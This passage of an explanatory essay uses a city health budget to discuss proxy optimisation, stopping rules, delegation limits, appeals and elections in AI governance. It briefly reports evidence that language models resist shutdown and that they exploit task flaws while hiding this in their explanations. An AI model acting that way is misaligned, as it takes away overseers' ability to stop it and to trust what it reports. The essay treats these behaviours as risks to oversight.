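$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_a \frac{\left(Q(a)-P(a)\right)^2}{P(a)}$$

Both gains are in standard deviations above the average ordinary plan. Here are the results for a correlation of 0.8, if scores follow a bell curve and the system picks at random from the best-scoring plans:

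| Plans the system picks from | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Best-scoring fifth | 1.40 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Best-scoring tenth | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |
| Best-scoring hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −4.13 |

A negative number means only that the correlation no longer rules out things getting worse. To be sure of an improvement, the city has to accept a much smaller gain on the proxy than it could have had.

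The city could estimate the correlation by asking a sample of patients about their care under ordinary plans, which is much easier than finding out how large the rarest errors are. But if the survey also leaves out something patients care about, the city won't know the true correlation. And once managers start gaming the waiting-time figures, the old correlation may no longer hold.

### Stopping, changing and combining proxies

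Neth suggests a rule that needs less mathematics, which he calls "chill optimization". The city builds the best proxy it can and pursues it until things start getting worse, then stops, looks for a better proxy and tries again. The city needs to know only whether true utility is going up or down, not how much there is.

In Neth's example of speed and listening, true utility rose from 6 to 6.58, then fell to 6, 5.17 and 4.25. Suppose each stage takes a year. If patients notice the first fall at once, the city stops the system when utility is 6 and is no worse off than when it started. If missed diagnoses take another year to be noticed, the city stops it at 5.17 and would have been better off without it.

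Neth admits that people may notice a decline late or misread its cause. A bad flu season could make the city switch off a system that was helping, and a slow improvement in people's general health could hide the harm a system was doing. The rule may also miss the best result, because the city stops at the first sign of trouble. It only works if the system allows people to turn it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks this problem is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

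Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a city could do better by repeatedly changing the proxy. At each step, the city works out how much true utility an extra unit of resources would add if spent on each feature. The proxy then covers only the features with the highest and lowest figures, while the other features stay fixed. For example, when speed is at 4 and listening is at 2, a little more spending on listening does four times as much good as the same spending on speed, so the system should move resources from speed to listening. Under their assumptions, repeating this leads to the best possible result.

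Neth objects that the city would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and if it could, it might not need a proxy. It would also have to hold the other features constant, which is hard to do without measuring them. The proof is mainly useful as a reason to keep changing what the system attends to, even if the city can't follow the method exactly.

A city could also use several proxies and require a plan to do well on all of them. If three proxies each let through one terrible plan in a thousand, and their errors are independent, only one terrible plan in a billion will pass all three. But if all three were trained on records that leave out listening, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second and third will add very little. Requiring agreement also loses some good plans. If each proxy wrongly rejects 5% of good plans, and their errors are independent,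 the three together will reject about 14%.

### What a council can hand over

These methods all change how the system pursues its goal, but the council can also change how much control it gives the system. Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on administrative law, the law governing public agencies, for rules on how much to delegate. Legislatures have long delegated work to agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims. Caputo is writing about using AI to govern AI, but a council that gives a system control of its health budget faces the same problem.

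In US law, Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and be especially explicit when it delegates major decisions. Caputo suggests that people might similarly let AI systems do the research for setting a risk threshold, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. People might keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, under much closer human control. He also thinks AI systems should have to give reasons and consider public comments.

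Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, divides agencies' decisions into three types:

- *Applying fixed criteria to many cases*, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit. He thinks AI can help most here.
- *Making technical rules*, such as air quality standards. AI can help people understand the evidence, but it can't remove scientific uncertainty.
- *Trading one important value against another*, such as privacy against security. He thinks AI should explain the choice but not make it.

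These match the levels of delegation fairly well. The council might set the following limits:

| Level | What the system may do | What the council keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Draft several budgets and show how they differ | The choice between them |
| Deciding cases under set rules | Approve home nursing, and refuse it with written reasons | The criteria, and a person who hears appeals |
| Choosing means to set ends | Move up to 2% of the budget between clinics each year | Minimum appointment lengths and any decision to close a clinic |
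| Choosing the ends | Show what different priorities would cost | The priorities |

The limits on moving money would protect listening even though the council can't measure it. But they would also block some good plans, such as replacing a failing clinic before the next council meeting. Caputo's 2025 paper calls its conclusions preliminary and offers no formula for setting these limits.

Even a system that only drafts budgets can make value judgements for the council. Caputo calls this "values laundering", meaning that a system hides a choice between values behind an apparently neutral calculation. Suppose the system finds three affordable budgets:

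| Budget | Average wait | Readmissions a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 days | 400 |
| B | 10 days | 430 |
| C | 9 days | 480 |

If the system recommends only B and calls it optimal, the council may not realise that it is making a trade-off. B is better than A only if cutting the wait by a day is worth at least 15 extra readmissions, and better than C only if it is worth fewer than 50. If councillors see all three budgets, they can debate whether a day is worth 15 readmissions. They should also ask how each budget affects appointment lengths, which the table doesn't show.

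### Reasons and appeals

A resident who is denied home nursing needs to know why before she can challenge the decision. Caputo observes that many people who lose a claim now get only a form letter citing obscure rules. A language model could explain which condition the resident failed to meet and what evidence might change the result. This would improve on the form letter and cost much less than having an official write every explanation.

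But a clear explanation isn't necessarily the true one. US courts require agencies to defend decisions with the reasons they actually had, not better ones they thought of later. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to check AI systems' reasoning more thoroughly than anyone can check an official's. However, Neth cites evidence that language models sometimes exploit flaws in a task and hide this when they explain their answers. Until checks on AI reasoning improve, the person hearing an appeal should look at the resident's circumstances as well as the system's letter.

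Abiri argues that an impartial second look also helps people accept a system's authority, and that a successful challenge should be able to change the rule as well as the individual result. Suppose the city's system refuses 1,000 residents a nurse and is wrong about 100 of them. If 20 of those 100 appeal and win, the other 80 still go without a nurse, but changing the rule that caused the mistakes could help them too.

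Appeals alone may not show how common the mistakes are, because frail or busy people often don't appeal. If a city checked 200 refusals at random and found about 20 mistakes, it could estimate that roughly a tenth of all refusals were wrong. Caputo similarly recommends using samples to measure error rates in large benefit programmes. A sample of refusals would still miss residents who never applied, so the city would have to look for them separately.

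If the supplier installs a new version of the system, this may also change who gets nursing, even if the council's criteria stay the same. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each model's purpose, tests and versions, and that a large enough change to a model require the same public process as a change to the rule it applies.

### Elections and the cost of delay

Appeals can correct a decision or a rule, but residents who think the council has chosen the wrong priorities need to be able to replace it. Elections let them do this without proving that anyone broke a rule or made an error.

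However, elections are slow. If the city votes every four years and the system moves money every week, the system will make about 200 changes between elections. Residents also have to judge the health budget, schools and roads with a single vote. A few hundred dialysis patients may not affect the result, so they need legal protections that a majority can't easily remove.

Public consultation gives people a say between elections, but organised groups often dominate it. Caputo explains that US agencies must invite comments on new rules and tend to prioritise comments from parties who might sue. Some challengers submit many studies and objections so that they can later accuse the agency of ignoring one. Changing a single number in the US standard for fine particles in the air recently took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

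Caputo hopes AI will help ordinary people understand proposals and write useful comments, and help agencies sort what they receive. But a company could use the same technology to send thousands of comments under different names. Caputo suggests grouping comments by the issue they raise, and counting duplicates as a sign of how many people care rather than as separate evidence. This would help with copied letters, but an agency would still have to work out whether real people had sent the letters.

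In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. The ruling moved power towards officials whom voters can more easily hold responsible. Caputo thinks the court is right that government has become too hard to understand, but worries that its remedy will leave agencies less able to deal with complicated problems. An elected leader who can dismiss every expert may also have nobody left to tell him that a measure is failing.

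Delay matters most when the harm is hard to reverse. A patient who needs home nursing for six months gains little from winning an appeal after eight. The city could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance when the system must stop. For example, if fewer than 80% of a random sample of patients said that their nurse had listened to them, the system would have to restore last year's appointment lengths until the council voted. An unlucky sample might sometimes interrupt a good plan, but patients wouldn't have to wait for an election to get their ten minutes back.
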